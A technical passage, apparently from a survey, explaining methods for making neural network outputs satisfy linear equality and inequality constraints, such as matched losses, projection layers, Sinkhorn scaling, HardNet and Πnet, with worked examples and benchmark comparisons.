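A sigmoid's pre-activation is the logarithm of the odds z/(1 − z), so the shift multiplies the odds of every share by about 0.49. Clay falls by 0.126, silt by 0.084 and sand by only 0.010. If the true shares are (0.05, 0.80, 0.15), as before, the squared error is 0.0024, compared with 0.0173 for orthogonal projection. We can't tell from one invented sample which correction is usually more accurate. But the shift keeps sand positive for any sample.

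With m constraints, each Newton step solves m linear equations,

(ADAᵀ)Δλ = −(Az − b),

where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes σ′. Suppose a reactor network with exponential outputs predicts flows of (9, 1, 0.2), when the balances require z₁ + z₂ = 10 and z₂ − z₃ = 2. Orthogonal projection gives (8.6, 1.4, −0.6), with a negative amount of ethylene. The shift solves both balances at λ ≈ (−0.13, 0.86) and gives about (7.92, 2.08, 0.08).

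Newton's method can fail if it starts where the nonlinearity is flat. With three sigmoid pre-activations of 6, the sum is almost 3 and the slopes add up to only 0.0074, so the first step takes λ to about −269, while the correct value is −6.69. At −269 all the slopes are practically zero, and the next step is meaningless. With one constraint, the residual always rises with λ, so an implementation can switch to bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the solution. With several constraints, it can shorten each Newton step until the loss derived below decreases.

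### Deriving the loss

A linear condition on σ(Wh + c) is nonlinear in the weights. To avoid this, Rangarajan and colleagues give each training example its own vector of auxiliary outputs, z, and require that Az = b. The vector z should stay close to the network's uncorrected output, v = σ(u).

They measure closeness with a Bregman divergence, which comes from a convex function ψ:

B(z‖v) = ψ(z) − ψ(v) − ψ′(v)(z − v),

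summed over the outputs. This is the height of ψ at z above its tangent at v. They choose ψ so that its derivative is the inverse of σ, which ties the divergence to the output nonlinearity. The table also lists φ, the integral of σ, which appears in the final loss.

| Output | φ(u) | B(z‖v) for one output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | u²/2 | ½(z − v)² |
| Exponential | eᵘ | z log(z/v) − z + v |
| Sigmoid | log(1 + eᵘ) | z log(z/v) + (1 − z) log((1 − z)/(1 − v)) |
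| Tanh | log cosh u | ½(1 + z) log((1 + z)/(1 + v)) + ½(1 − z) log((1 − z)/(1 − v)) |

The training problem is to minimise over the weights, and maximise over all z with Az = b, the difference

B(y‖v) − B(z‖v).

For given weights, the first term is fixed, so the maximisation finds the permitted z closest to v. It's a projection with a different notion of distance. Taking a difference makes the ψ(v) terms cancel, and since ψ′(v) = u, what remains is

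(z − y)ᵀu − Σψ(z) + Σψ(y).

This is linear in u, and therefore in W and c for fixed h.

The next step is to add λᵀ(Az − b). The resulting Lagrangian is concave in z and the constraint on z is affine, so strong duality holds if some permitted point lies inside the range of σ. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives

u + Aᵀλ = σ⁻¹(z), so z = σ(u + Aᵀλ).

This is where the shift comes from. Substituting this z back into the Lagrangian eliminates the auxiliary outputs. Since ψ and φ have derivatives that are inverse functions, zᵀ(u + Aᵀλ) − Σψ(z) equals Σφ(u + Aᵀλ), up to a constant. Dropping terms that don't depend on the weights or λ leaves

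−yᵀu − bᵀλ + Σφ(u + Aᵀλ).

If the target satisfies Ay = b, this becomes the loss that Rangarajan and colleagues use:

ℓ = −yᵀ(u + Aᵀλ) + Σφ(u + Aᵀλ).

Since φ′ = σ, its gradient with respect to λ is

−Ay + Aσ(u + Aᵀλ) = Az − b.

So the gradient is the residual, and minimising the loss over λ is the same as satisfying the constraint. The original problem had a minimisation and a maximisation, but only minimisations remain.

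The last substitution matters when targets are noisy. If the measured shares sum to 1.22, the version with yᵀAᵀλ has the gradient Az − 1.22, so at its minimum the outputs also sum to 1.22. Keeping −bᵀλ in the loss makes them sum to 1.

Up to a constant, ℓ equals B(y‖z), the divergence of the corrected output from the target. Minimising ℓ over λ therefore also finds the shift that brings the output closest to the target. This holds for every target that satisfies the constraint, and the layer needs only b to find the shift. For the soil sample and its true shares, the divergence falls from 0.122 to 0.044. The difference, 0.077, is the divergence between the corrected and uncorrected outputs, so the divergences add up as the squared distances did in orthogonal projection. The guarantee covers only this divergence, so the squared error could still rise for some samples.

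### Convexity in the last layer

Rangarajan and colleagues state without proof that the loss is convex in the top-layer weights and the multipliers, but the proof is short. For fixed h, every entry of Wh + c + Aᵀλ is linear in (W, c, λ). The first term of ℓ is linear in these entries. The second applies φ to each entry, and φ is convex because its derivative σ is increasing. A convex function of a linear expression is convex, so ℓ is convex in (W, c, λ), and so is its sum over the training examples, each with its own λ.

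Minimising a jointly convex function over some of its variables gives a convex function of the others. Solving for all the multipliers therefore leaves a convex problem in W and c, with every constraint satisfied. All weights are permitted, whereas the earlier formulation restricted them to a curved set.

This depends on matching the loss to the nonlinearity, an idea that predates constrained outputs. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, define the matching loss for a single neuron as

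∫ (σ(s) − y) ds, from s = σ⁻¹(y) to s = σ⁻¹(z).

This loss equals B(y‖z). It gives squared error for a linear output and relative entropy for a sigmoid. Its second derivative with respect to the pre-activation is the slope of σ, which is positive, so the neuron's training problem is convex.

They also show that without matching, a sigmoid neuron with d inputs and squared error can have ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ local minima for some sets of n training examples, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. For instance, ten examples with two inputs can produce 25 local minima. If the neuron can fit all the examples exactly, no local minimum is worse than the global one, but training may still be slow in flat regions. For a target of 0 and an output of 0.99, the derivative of half the squared error with respect to the pre-activation is only 0.0098, whereas the derivative of the matched loss is 0.99.

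The convexity doesn't extend to the deeper layers, because W multiplies an h that depends on their trainable weights. Averaging two good settings of the weights can therefore give a worse one, as in the earlier example with weights of 2 and 3. *Worst-case Loss Bounds for Single Neurons* (Helmbold, Kivinen and Warmuth) similarly limits its guarantees to single neurons and cites local minima as the obstacle in multilayer networks.

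The matched loss still simplifies training of the whole network. Once the layer has found λ, the derivative of the loss with respect to λ is zero, so the gradient with respect to u is z − y. Backpropagation can start from this gradient without differentiating through the Newton steps. If the solver stops early, the gradient is only approximate.

Adding Aᵀμ to u, for any vector μ, changes the solution from λ to λ − μ and leaves z unchanged, so the loss doesn't control how far the uncorrected outputs are from the constraint. A user who trains with the shift and later omits it to save time could get much larger residuals than with an ordinary network.

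### Softmax and Sinkhorn scaling

For exponential outputs that must sum to 1, the equation for λ has a closed-form solution:

exp(λ)Σexp(uₖ) = 1, so λ = −log Σexp(uₖ).

Substituting this λ into the output gives softmax. Substituting it into the loss gives −yᵀu + log Σexp(uₖ), plus a constant, which is the usual loss for training a classifier. With the soil network's pre-activations, λ is about −2.25. Rangarajan and colleagues instead started from the classifier's loss, found a Lagrangian that produces it, and replaced the exponential and the row of ones with general choices.

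With exponential outputs, adding λ to a pre-activation multiplies the output by exp(λ). If the raw shares (0.02, 0.90, 0.30) had come from exponential outputs, the correction would divide each by their sum, 1.22, and give (0.016, 0.738, 0.246). Clay's share stays much higher than with sigmoids, so the choice of nonlinearity affects how the layer divides the correction among the shares, even when both versions keep them between 0 and 1.

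Problems with row and column totals have more than one constraint, but scaling still works. Suppose two quarries must each ship 5 tonnes, and two building sites must receive 6 and 4 tonnes. A network with exponential outputs predicts these shipments:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Quarry 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each row and each column has its own multiplier, and each shipment's pre-activation is shifted by the sum of its row and column multipliers. Sinkhorn scaling alternates between solving for the row multipliers and solving for the column multipliers, holding the other set fixed each time. In practice, it rescales each row to its correct total, then each column, and repeats. The first row scaling gives (3.33, 1.67) and (1.25, 3.75), which leaves each column total off by 1.42 tonnes. After one column scaling and another row scaling, each is off by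 0.24 tonnes. The process converges to (4, 1) and (2, 3), which satisfies all four totals.

The row totals and the column totals must have the same sum, here 10 tonnes. One of the four constraints is then redundant, so the multipliers aren't unique. Adding a number to both row multipliers and subtracting it from both column multipliers doesn't change the shipments. The shipments are still unique, and the alternating method works without removing the redundant constraint.

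### Conditions for the method

The layer needs the value of b when it makes a prediction. This is easy for shares, where b is 1, and for the reactor, where b comes from the feed rates. If b depends on something unknown until later, such as a measured total, the method can enforce the constraint only with a predicted value of b.

A solution exists only if some output strictly inside the range of σ satisfies the constraint. For example, if both reactor feeds are zero, all the outgoing flows must be zero, but an exponential output is always positive. Newton's method then drives λ towards minus infinity without reaching a solution. When an interior solution exists and no row of A is redundant, the λ that satisfies the constraint is unique.

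The uniqueness argument requires σ to be strictly increasing, which rules out ordinary ReLUs. A smooth version such as log(1 + eᵘ) works. Its integral φ has no elementary formula, but solving for λ uses only σ and its slope, and backpropagation uses only z − y.

Matching the loss to σ matters for convexity and for this simple gradient, but the constraint holds with any loss. A network with sigmoid outputs can use the same shift, train on squared error, and still satisfy Az = b, but the gradient calculation must then include how λ changes with u.

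Finally, λ has to be solved for separately for each prediction. Softmax requires only a sum, and a single constraint usually takes a few quick Newton steps. With hundreds of constraints, each step requires solving a linear system with one equation per constraint for every input, whereas orthogonal projection with a fixed A can reuse one stored matrix.

### The XOR experiment

Rangarajan and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial problem based on XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They trained an ordinary network on 2,000 points, with layers of 5, 10, 4 and 1 units after the two inputs. They then used the weights from the 10-unit layer to the 4-unit layer as A.

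A second network had to reproduce the ten sigmoid values of the first network's second layer while satisfying four constraints, which required A times its outputs to equal A times those values. Each of the 2,000 input points therefore had four multipliers. The solver used gradient descent, with a step size that started at 0.1 and halved when it was too large. It stopped when the average change in the loss fell below 0.005, or after 1,000 iterations. Training took 100 passes through the data, and the experiment was repeated 1,000 times.

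The average number of solver iterations fell during training as the outputs approached their targets, but in the worst cases the solver still needed many iterations. In these runs, the solver computed the multipliers from scratch in every pass. When Rangarajan and colleagues instead started each solve from the previous pass's multipliers, the total number of iterations fell, even though they had also tightened the stopping threshold from 0.005 to 0.001.

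The experiment shows that training with the shift is feasible, but it provides little evidence of its benefits. Rangarajan and colleagues didn't compare its accuracy with that of an unconstrained network, a penalty or a projection. They reported iterations and losses but not final residuals or running times, and a small change in the loss doesn't guarantee a small residual. The constraints came from another network's weights, and finding b required computing the full target first. Doing that would be pointless in a practical application.

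The iteration counts are probably higher than necessary, since Newton's method would need to solve only four equations at each step. Reusing multipliers helps only when the same examples come up again, because a new input at prediction time has no earlier solution to start from.

### The same loss for other sets

Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, had already derived the difference of divergences for a much wider class of constraints. A Fenchel–Young loss has the form

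L(u; y) = Ω*(u) + Ω(y) − uᵀy,

where Ω is a convex function and Ω*(u) is the largest value of uᵀz − Ω(z) over all z. To build in a constraint, they set Ω equal to ψ, summed over the outputs, on the permitted set and to infinity elsewhere. The z that attains the maximum is then the Bregman projection of σ(u) onto that set, and the loss equals B(y‖v) − B(z‖v).

For the set Az = b, this is the loss of Rangarajan and colleagues with λ already solved for. The general theory covers any convex set, including polytopes such as the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to one. In every case the loss is convex in u and its gradient is z − y.

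When the only constraint is Az = b and a solution lies inside the range of σ, the Fenchel–Young loss equals B(y‖z), the divergence of the network's corrected output from the target. The network can then train on this divergence directly, and the problem in the last layer is still convex. For a general convex set, B(y‖z) may be nonconvex in u, and the Fenchel–Young loss is only a convex upper bound on it.

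*Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (Blondel, 2019) tested this approach on ranking problems, with much stronger comparisons than the XOR experiment. A ranking of k items can be written as a k × k table of zeros and ones in which every row and column sums to 1. The models were linear, and their output layer projected positive scores onto tables with the same row and column sums. Sinkhorn scaling can compute this projection in a number of operations that grows as k² divided by the required precision, but the experiments used a general-purpose optimiser.

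The constrained loss reduced the ranking error on four of six datasets compared with training without a projection, and left it unchanged on the other two. The error fell from 8.46 to 6.25 on one dataset and from 18.52 to 2.96 on another. Both versions converted their final predictions into valid rankings, so the improvement must have come from training. Constraining only the rows, which amounts to one softmax per row, was better on one dataset, worse on four and equal on one.

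Projections based on squared distance performed about as well as those based on relative entropy, so the choice of divergence may matter less for accuracy than the soil example implies, at least when both projections keep the outputs in range. The framework is still used, for example in *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025).

### Successive linearisation

If the loss doesn't match σ, there is less reason to restrict the shift to the form Aᵀλ. A more general option is to treat Aσ(u) = b as a nonlinear equation in u and solve it by repeated linear approximation. *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) uses this approach for nonlinear constraints on a network's outputs. Its layer linearises the constraint around the current point, projects onto the linear approximation, and repeats until the residual is small enough.

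Applied to the pre-activations, each step is

u ← u − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(Aσ(u) − b), with J = AD.

For the soil sample, two steps reduce the residual from 0.22 to 0.030 and then to 0.00009, and the shares become about (0.018, 0.846, 0.136). The sand share hardly changes because its sigmoid is nearly flat, so moving its pre-activation does little to correct the sum. Each step projects from the latest point instead of the original one, so the result satisfies the constraint but may not be the closest point that does.

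Lastrucci and Schweidtmann prove that the residual converges to zero under three conditions:

- the constraint function is twice continuously differentiable near a permitted point,
- its Jacobian J has full row rank there, meaning that no constraint is locally redundant, and
- the starting point is close enough.

They don't guarantee convergence from an arbitrary start. With the three pre-activations of 6, for example, the first step again moves each of them by about −269. The rank condition holds there, but the slopes are so small that the linear approximation is useless over the distance needed to satisfy the constraint.

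The method also adapts training to this limitation. In each forward pass, it checks whether one projection step reduces the prediction error, and uses the raw output if it doesn't. Early training is therefore often unconstrained. An extra loss term penalises the distance between the raw and corrected outputs, which keeps the network near the constraint and reduces the number of steps it needs at prediction time.

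In one test, a network had to learn two oscillating functions linked by (z₁/2)² + x² + z₂ = 0 from 100 training points. An ordinary network had an average percentage error of 0.34% and violated the constraint by up to 17%. A network trained with a penalty for violating the constraint had an error of 0.94%. ENFORCE reduced the error to 0.06% and satisfied the constraint to within 10⁻⁶, but took about 6 extra milliseconds per 1,000 predictions. If the constraint is linear in the outputs and the layer works on the outputs directly, ENFORCE needs only one step, the ordinary orthogonal projection, which can move the outputs outside the range of σ.

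Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, reduce the risk of huge steps by adding a damping term ε. For an equality constraint with residual r, the step becomes

−Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r.

With ε = 0.3, the three pre-activations of 6 move by only about 0.016 in the first step. The method still converges, but slowly, taking roughly 80 steps to bring the residual below 0.001.

Their theorem concerns V, half the squared length of the residual vector. It assumes that the gradient of V changes at a rate of at most L, that the constraint function changes at a rate of at most G, and that ε is greater than L/2. It also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of V's gradient is at least 2μ times the difference between V and its minimum. If a permitted point exists, V then shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. For a single linear constraint whose coefficients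 form a vector of length 1, L = μ = G = 1. With ε = 1, the theorem guarantees that V falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the residual halves. Damping slows convergence in this case, since an undamped projection would remove the residual in one step.

For sigmoid pre-activations, the condition on μ is the hard one to meet. The square of the smallest singular value of J is a sufficient value for μ, provided it stays above zero throughout the region. When three pre-activations all equal 6, that square is only about 0.00002, and it approaches zero as the outputs approach their limits. The guaranteed rate can therefore be extremely slow, even if the actual steps speed up later.

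Goertzen and colleagues tested HardNet++ on steering a simulated vehicle around an obstacle, a problem with 50 unknowns and 30 nonlinear equations of motion. They used 500 damped steps per prediction. Over 100 starting positions, the equations had an average residual of 0.0013, but the largest was 0.058. A fixed number of damped steps is therefore not enough for a constraint with a strict tolerance, and the layer has to check the residual before it returns a prediction. DC3, which solves for some variables from the others, satisfied the equations exactly, but the objective value of its plans was on average 13.6% above the optimum, compared with 1.4% for HardNet++.

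## Equality constraints combined with bounds and inequalities

Shifting the pre-activations of sigmoid or exponential outputs can't produce an exact zero, so it doesn't suit a valve that can close completely or a portfolio that leaves out most stocks. It also can't impose an inequality that involves several outputs at once. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (Yang, Gu and Yuan, 2026) trains a network to divide money among 493 stocks. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, and a group of stocks chosen by experts must receive a minimum share.

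Equality and inequality constraints together have the form Az = b and Gz ≤ g, where each row of G and g gives one inequality. Bounds are the simplest inequalities. For example, z₁ ≥ 0 is the same as −z₁ ≤ 0. If the constraints keep every output within finite limits, the permitted set is a polytope. For three non-negative shares that sum to one, it is the triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For the reactor with 10 units of benzene and 8 of ethylene, the flows (t, 10 − t, 8 − t) are non-negative when t is between 0 and 8, so the polytope is the line segment from (0, 10, 8) to (8, 2, 0).

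### Finding the active bounds

Orthogonal projection onto the plane of shares that sum to one turned (0.02, 0.90, 0.30) into (−0.053, 0.827, 0.227), which lies outside the triangle. To find the closest point z′ in the triangle, we give each bound its own multiplier μ. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives, for every share,

z′ₖ = zₖ − λ + μₖ.

Unlike λ, the multipliers μₖ can't be negative, and μₖ must be zero unless the bound is active, meaning that z′ₖ = 0. If we knew which bounds were active, we could treat them as equalities and use the ordinary projection formula. So one way to solve the problem is to guess and check:

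| Guess | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No active bound | (−0.053, 0.827, 0.227) | sand is negative |
| Clay is zero | (0.06, 0.94, 0) | clay's multiplier is −0.34 |
| Sand is zero | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | sand's multiplier is 0.08 |

The negative multiplier in the second row means raising clay above zero would bring the result closer to the raw output. In the third row, silt and clay initially total 1.20, so each falls by λ = 0.10. Sand's multiplier is then 0 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.08, which is allowed. The resulting point, (0, 0.8, 0.2), passes every check, and because the problem is convex, it is the closest one.

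The squared error against the same true shares, (0.05, 0.80, 0.15), is 0.0050, compared with 0.0173 after the equality-only projection and 0.0334 for the raw output. Projecting onto a polytope that contains the target never increases the squared error, because the directions from the projected point to the raw output and to the target form an angle of at least 90 degrees.

Each set of active bounds has its own linear formula, and the difficulty is choosing among them. Three shares have seven possible sets, since at least one share must stay positive, and 30 shares have more than a billion. Shares do allow a shortcut. We can subtract λ from every share, replace negative results with zero, and adjust λ until the total is 1, which requires a search over only one number. With several equalities and a lower and upper bound on each output, the solution is similarly

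z′ = clip(z − Aᵀλ),

where clip moves each value to the nearest point within its bounds. This is the formula from the previous section with clipping as the nonlinearity, apart from the sign of λ. But clipping is flat outside the bounds, so Newton's method can run into a singular system.

Inequalities that involve several outputs need their own multipliers. A single inequality a·z ≤ g still has a closed-form projection, which subtracts (max(a·z − g, 0)/‖a‖²) a from z. Min and Azizan (2024) point out in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees* that no such formula exists in general for several inequalities.

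Projection also moves every raw output that lies outside the polytope onto its boundary. A prediction of exactly zero sand may be right, but it gives an infinite relative-entropy loss if the sample contains any sand. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds layers after the projection to make the interior easier to reach.

### Solving a quadratic program for each input

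Finding the closest point in a polytope is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. OptNet (2017) puts a quadratic program solver inside a network as a layer, and the package cvxpylayers (2019) extends this to a wider class of convex problems. These layers accept any linear equalities and inequalities, and all the constraint data can change from one input to the next. Their outputs satisfy the constraints up to the solver's tolerance. Their derivatives need extra conditions, which the next section covers.

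The main objection is the time it takes to solve an optimization problem for every example at every training step. In *Πnet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) compared cvxpylayers with their own projection layer on problems with 100 outputs. For a batch of 1,024 problems, cvxpylayers took 2.6 seconds, while their layer took 0.014 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU). Training for 25 passes through the data took about ten minutes with cvxpylayers and 4 seconds with their layer. Cvxpylayers runs only on ordinary processors, but hardware explains only part of the difference, since their layer took 0.096 seconds per batch without a GPU. Both methods produced solutions with objective values about 0.35% above the optimum.

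### Alternating between equations and bounds

Πnet is faster because it divides the projection into two easy parts. It introduces auxiliary outputs s = Gz, so that every inequality becomes a bound on one entry of s. The constraints are then the equations Az = b and Gz − s = 0, plus bounds on individual variables. Projecting onto the equations takes a few matrix operations, and projecting onto the bounds only requires clipping.

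Simply alternating between the two projections would lead to a permitted point, but not necessarily the closest one. Πnet uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which keeps a working point and repeats three steps:

1. Project the working point onto the equations. The result is the current answer.
2. Go from the working point through the current answer and the same distance beyond it, take a weighted average with the raw output, and clip the result to the bounds.
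3. Add the difference between the clipped point and the current answer to the working point.

For the soil sample, starting from the raw output and using equal weights in step 2, the current answers are:

| Round | Sand | Silt | Clay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0533 | 0.8267 | 0.2267 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.0178 | 0.8089 | 0.2089 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.0059 | 0.8030 | 0.2030 | 1 |

Each round divides the negative amount of sand by three, so after ten rounds it is about −0.000003. The sum stays at 1 because the layer returns the point from step 1. Πnet therefore satisfies the equalities to within rounding error after any number of rounds, but the bounds only approximately. Returning the clipped point from step 2 would satisfy the bounds exactly but the equalities only approximately. In the third round, that point is (0, 0.803, 0.203), which sums to 1.006.

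This is a sensible choice for mass balances, but even a tiny negative share causes an error if a later calculation takes its logarithm. Clipping the share to zero would violate the sum constraint by the same amount. If slightly tighter bounds still leave a feasible point, a safer fix is to use them, for example by requiring each share to be at least 0.00001, and to run enough rounds to bring the violation below that margin.

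The method converges if some point satisfies all the constraints, with the inequalities holding strictly. The constraint data may depend on the input, but if A or G does, each input requires a new matrix factorisation. Grontas and colleagues rescale the constraint matrix to speed up convergence, and they choose the number of rounds and two other settings automatically on validation data.

### Completion followed by gradient steps

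After completion, *DC3* reduces any violation of the inequalities by gradient descent. It changes only the predicted outputs p and recomputes the others after each step, so the equalities still hold.

Suppose the network predicts 0.90 for silt and 0.30 for clay, so completion gives −0.20 for sand. The squared violation is 0.04, and its derivative with respect to each predicted share is 0.4. A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers silt and clay by 0.04 each and raises sand to −0.12. Each further step multiplies the violation by 0.6, so sand is about −0.0012 after ten steps.

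For linear constraints, the correction steps converge to a permitted point with a suitable step size, but a fixed number of steps does not guarantee that the inequalities hold exactly. DC3 takes only a few steps during training and can take more after training. Its training loss also penalizes violations, because the correction works best when it starts near the permitted set. The method also handles nonlinear constraints, provided that some procedure can solve the equalities for the remaining outputs.

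### Moving towards a permitted point

Projection finds the permitted point closest to the network's output. A simpler method starts from a point z₀ that is known to satisfy all the constraints and moves towards the output until it reaches a boundary. Konstantinov and Utkin build a layer on this idea in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks* (2023), and RAYEN, from the same year, also uses it.

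If the network supplies a direction r, the inequality in row i of G becomes active at the step length

αᵢ = (gᵢ − Gᵢ·z₀) / (Gᵢ·r),

and the smallest positive αᵢ is the largest permitted step. Konstantinov and Utkin multiply this step by a sigmoid of another network output, so the network can choose any fraction of the distance to the boundary. They handle equalities by writing the outputs as z₀ + Nt, as in completion, and applying the method to t. Calculating the step takes a number of operations proportional to the number of outputs times the number of inequalities.

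For the soil shares, equal thirds are an obvious interior point. On the line from there to (−0.053, 0.827, 0.227), sand reaches zero after 86% of the distance, at about (0, 0.759, 0.241). This point satisfies the sum and all the bounds exactly, but it depends on the choice of interior point and isn't the closest feasible point. Its squared error is 0.0126, compared with 0.0050 for projection, which gives the closest point, (0, 0.8, 0.2).

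RAYEN computes its interior point in advance, so it doesn't directly apply to constraints that change with the input, such as the reactor's balances when the feed varies. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) presents another layer that avoids iterative solvers.

Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, solve this problem by making the interior point a function of the input. Their model has two parts. The task network is an ordinary network followed by orthogonal projection onto the equalities. The safe network is a linear function Fx whose output satisfies every constraint for every input x in a declared set. The final output is

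(1 − α) × task output + α × safe output,

with the smallest α that removes all the violations.

Suppose the reactor's benzene feed can range from 8 to 12 units and its ethylene feed from 6 to 10. One safe rule is that half the ethylene reacts, which always leaves at least 3 units of each chemical in the outgoing stream. With feeds of 10 and 8, this rule gives (4, 6, 4). If the task network predicts (9, 1, −1), the ethylene flow, which is the third entry, is negative. Averaging the two outputs with a weight of α = 1/5 on the safe one raises that flow to zero and gives (8, 2, 0). With feeds of 4 and 10, which are outside the declared range, the safe rule would leave −1 unit of benzene.

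Before the task network is trained, a linear program finds the F that maximises the smallest margin by which the safe output satisfies the inequalities. The declared set contains infinitely many inputs, but a finite number of equations covers them all. These equations express each margin, minus its required minimum, as a non-negative combination of the inequalities that define the set. If A or G also depends linearly on x, the calculation becomes a semidefinite program, which takes more computation. In some problems, no linear rule satisfies the constraints for every declared input, so the method can't be used in this form.

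### Extensions of Sinkhorn scaling

LinSATNet (2023) extends Sinkhorn scaling from row and column totals to other linear constraints. The outputs must lie between 0 and 1, and all the coefficients and limits must be non-negative. The reactor's second balance, z₂ − z₃ = 2, has a negative coefficient, so it would have to be rewritten first. The outputs satisfy the constraints only in the limit of many rescaling steps. Min and Azizan list LinSATNet among the methods for constraints that don't depend on the input, but its limits can vary between inputs. In a test of matching points between pairs of images, for example, Yang and colleagues set a different cap on the number of matches for each pair.

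GLinSAT (2024) uses accelerated gradient descent and allows negative coefficients, but Grontas and colleagues note that it still requires the permitted set to be bounded. Each gradient step only multiplies by the constraint matrix, so the matrix can in principle differ between inputs. The accuracy again depends on the number of steps.

Yang and colleagues compared LinSATNet with exact projection on the stock portfolio and image matching tasks. Projection gave much smaller constraint violations, better task results, and shorter training times. They were testing their own method, but one would expect smaller violations from a solver that runs to a tight tolerance than from a limited number of rescaling steps.

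### Closed-form corrections

Min and Azizan's HardNet gets an exact result in one pass by giving up on finding the closest point. It uses completion for the equalities and rewrites the inequalities in terms of the predicted outputs p, as G̃p ≤ g̃. It then computes

p′ = p − G̃⁺ max(G̃p − g̃, 0),

where G̃⁺ = G̃ᵀ(G̃G̃ᵀ)⁻¹. Multiplying both sides by G̃ shows why this works. Each violated inequality moves exactly to its limit, while the left-hand side of each satisfied one stays the same.

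Suppose the soil network again predicts 0.90 for silt and 0.30 for clay, and the only inequalities are that sand and clay must be non-negative. Sand starts at −0.20 and moves to zero. Clay already satisfies its bound and stays at 0.30, so only silt changes to compensate, falling to 0.70. The result is (0, 0.7, 0.3) instead of the closest point, (0, 0.8, 0.2).

The formula requires the rows of G̃ to be linearly independent, so the equalities and inequalities together can't outnumber the outputs. Adding the bound on silt gives four constraints on three outputs, and G̃G̃ᵀ no longer has an inverse. Software could use a general pseudoinverse instead, but in this example that would leave sand at −0.067. So HardNet can't enforce all the constraints on three soil shares, though it works well for problems with many outputs and few inequalities. The constraint data can depend on the input, as long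 as the rows stay independent. Goertzen and colleagues add that repeatedly applying the step to nonlinear constraints can fail to converge because the step keeps satisfied constraints unchanged.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove this restriction by trying combinations of constraints. Their layer treats each combination as a set of equations and projects the raw output onto the solutions. It discards the candidates that violate any constraint and returns the remaining candidate closest to the raw output. If the permitted set isn't empty, at least one candidate satisfies every constraint. A second network can move each candidate along the surface defined by its equations. Without the second network, the layer computes the exact orthogonal projection by the same guess-and-check method as in the soil example.

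The drawback is the number of guesses, which can reach 2ᵏ − 1 for k inequalities. In one experiment with five outputs, three equalities and five inequalities, writing each equality as two inequalities gives 11 constraints and 1,023 combinations to try. A reduced version, which tries only single constraints and the largest combinations, has 473 to try and took about 45% less time. For 100 outputs with 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, even the reduced version would have more than 10⁴⁰ combinations to try. Removing the equalities first would still leave about 10¹⁵ for the full version.

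In that experiment, CAffNet satisfied all the constraints and came close to the objective value of the conventional solver IPOPT (−0.343 against −0.349, where lower is better). It took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems, compared with 26 seconds for IPOPT. HardNet took less than 2 milliseconds but violated nearly every equality, by up to about 0.014. Those violations probably result from how Zhao and colleagues set up the comparison, since HardNet's completion step satisfies equalities exactly. The number of constraints also exceeded HardNet's limit.

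The table compares the layers, ignoring rounding errors:

| Layer | Linear constraints it accepts | Can the constraints depend on the input? | What holds | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptNet, cvxpylayers | any | yes | everything, to the solver's tolerance | a full solve |
| Πnet | any | yes | equalities exactly, inequalities approximately | a set number of short rounds |
| DC3 | any that allow completion | yes | equalities exactly, inequalities in the limit | a set number of gradient steps |
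| RAYEN | any with a known interior point | not directly | everything | one step-length calculation |
| Decision rules | any with a linear safe rule | yes, linearly | everything, for declared inputs | two outputs and a mixing weight |
| LinSATNet | non-negative coefficients, outputs from 0 to 1 | limits only, in practice | everything, in the limit | repeated rescaling |
| HardNet | independent, no more than the outputs | yes | everything | one matrix calculation |
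| CAffNet | any | yes | everything | one projection per combination |

### The Πnet benchmark

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on a family of problems that DC3 had introduced. The task is to minimise zᵀQz + qᵀz, or a nonconvex version with qᵀsin(z) in place of qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ g. Only b, the network's input, changes between problems. The small problems have 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large ones have 1,000 variables and 500 of each type of constraint. For each size, they used 7,952 problems for training, 1,024 for validation and 1,024 for testing.

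The experiments compared Πnet with DC3 and with JAXopt, a software library whose quadratic-program solver can run on a GPU. All three used a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on the objective itself, without known solutions. DC3 also added its usual penalty to the objective. The conventional solvers were OSQP for the convex problems and IPOPT for the nonconvex ones.

The constraint violation was the largest amount by which a solution missed any equality or inequality. The relative suboptimality was the percentage by which its objective value exceeded the solver's, or zero if its value was lower. A solution passed if the violation was at most 0.001 and the suboptimality at most 5%, which is somewhat looser than is usual for numerical solvers.

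On the nonconvex problems, Πnet passed both tests in the vast majority of cases. DC3's objective values were too high at both sizes, and on the large problems its constraint violations were also too large for its solutions to be useful. JAXopt did better than DC3 but worse than Πnet, and took about 14 hours to train on the large problems. Results on the convex problems were similar.

These are the median times for one problem and for a batch of 1,024:

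| Objective and method | Small, one | Small, batch | Large, one | Large, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconvex, Πnet | 5.6 ms | 13 ms | 6.3 ms | 0.28 s |
| Nonconvex, DC3 | 1.9 ms | 2.0 ms | 1.6 ms | 0.025 s |
| Nonconvex, JAXopt | 13 ms | 137 ms | 58 ms | 19 s |
| Nonconvex, IPOPT | 33 ms | 42 s | 10 s | 3 hours |
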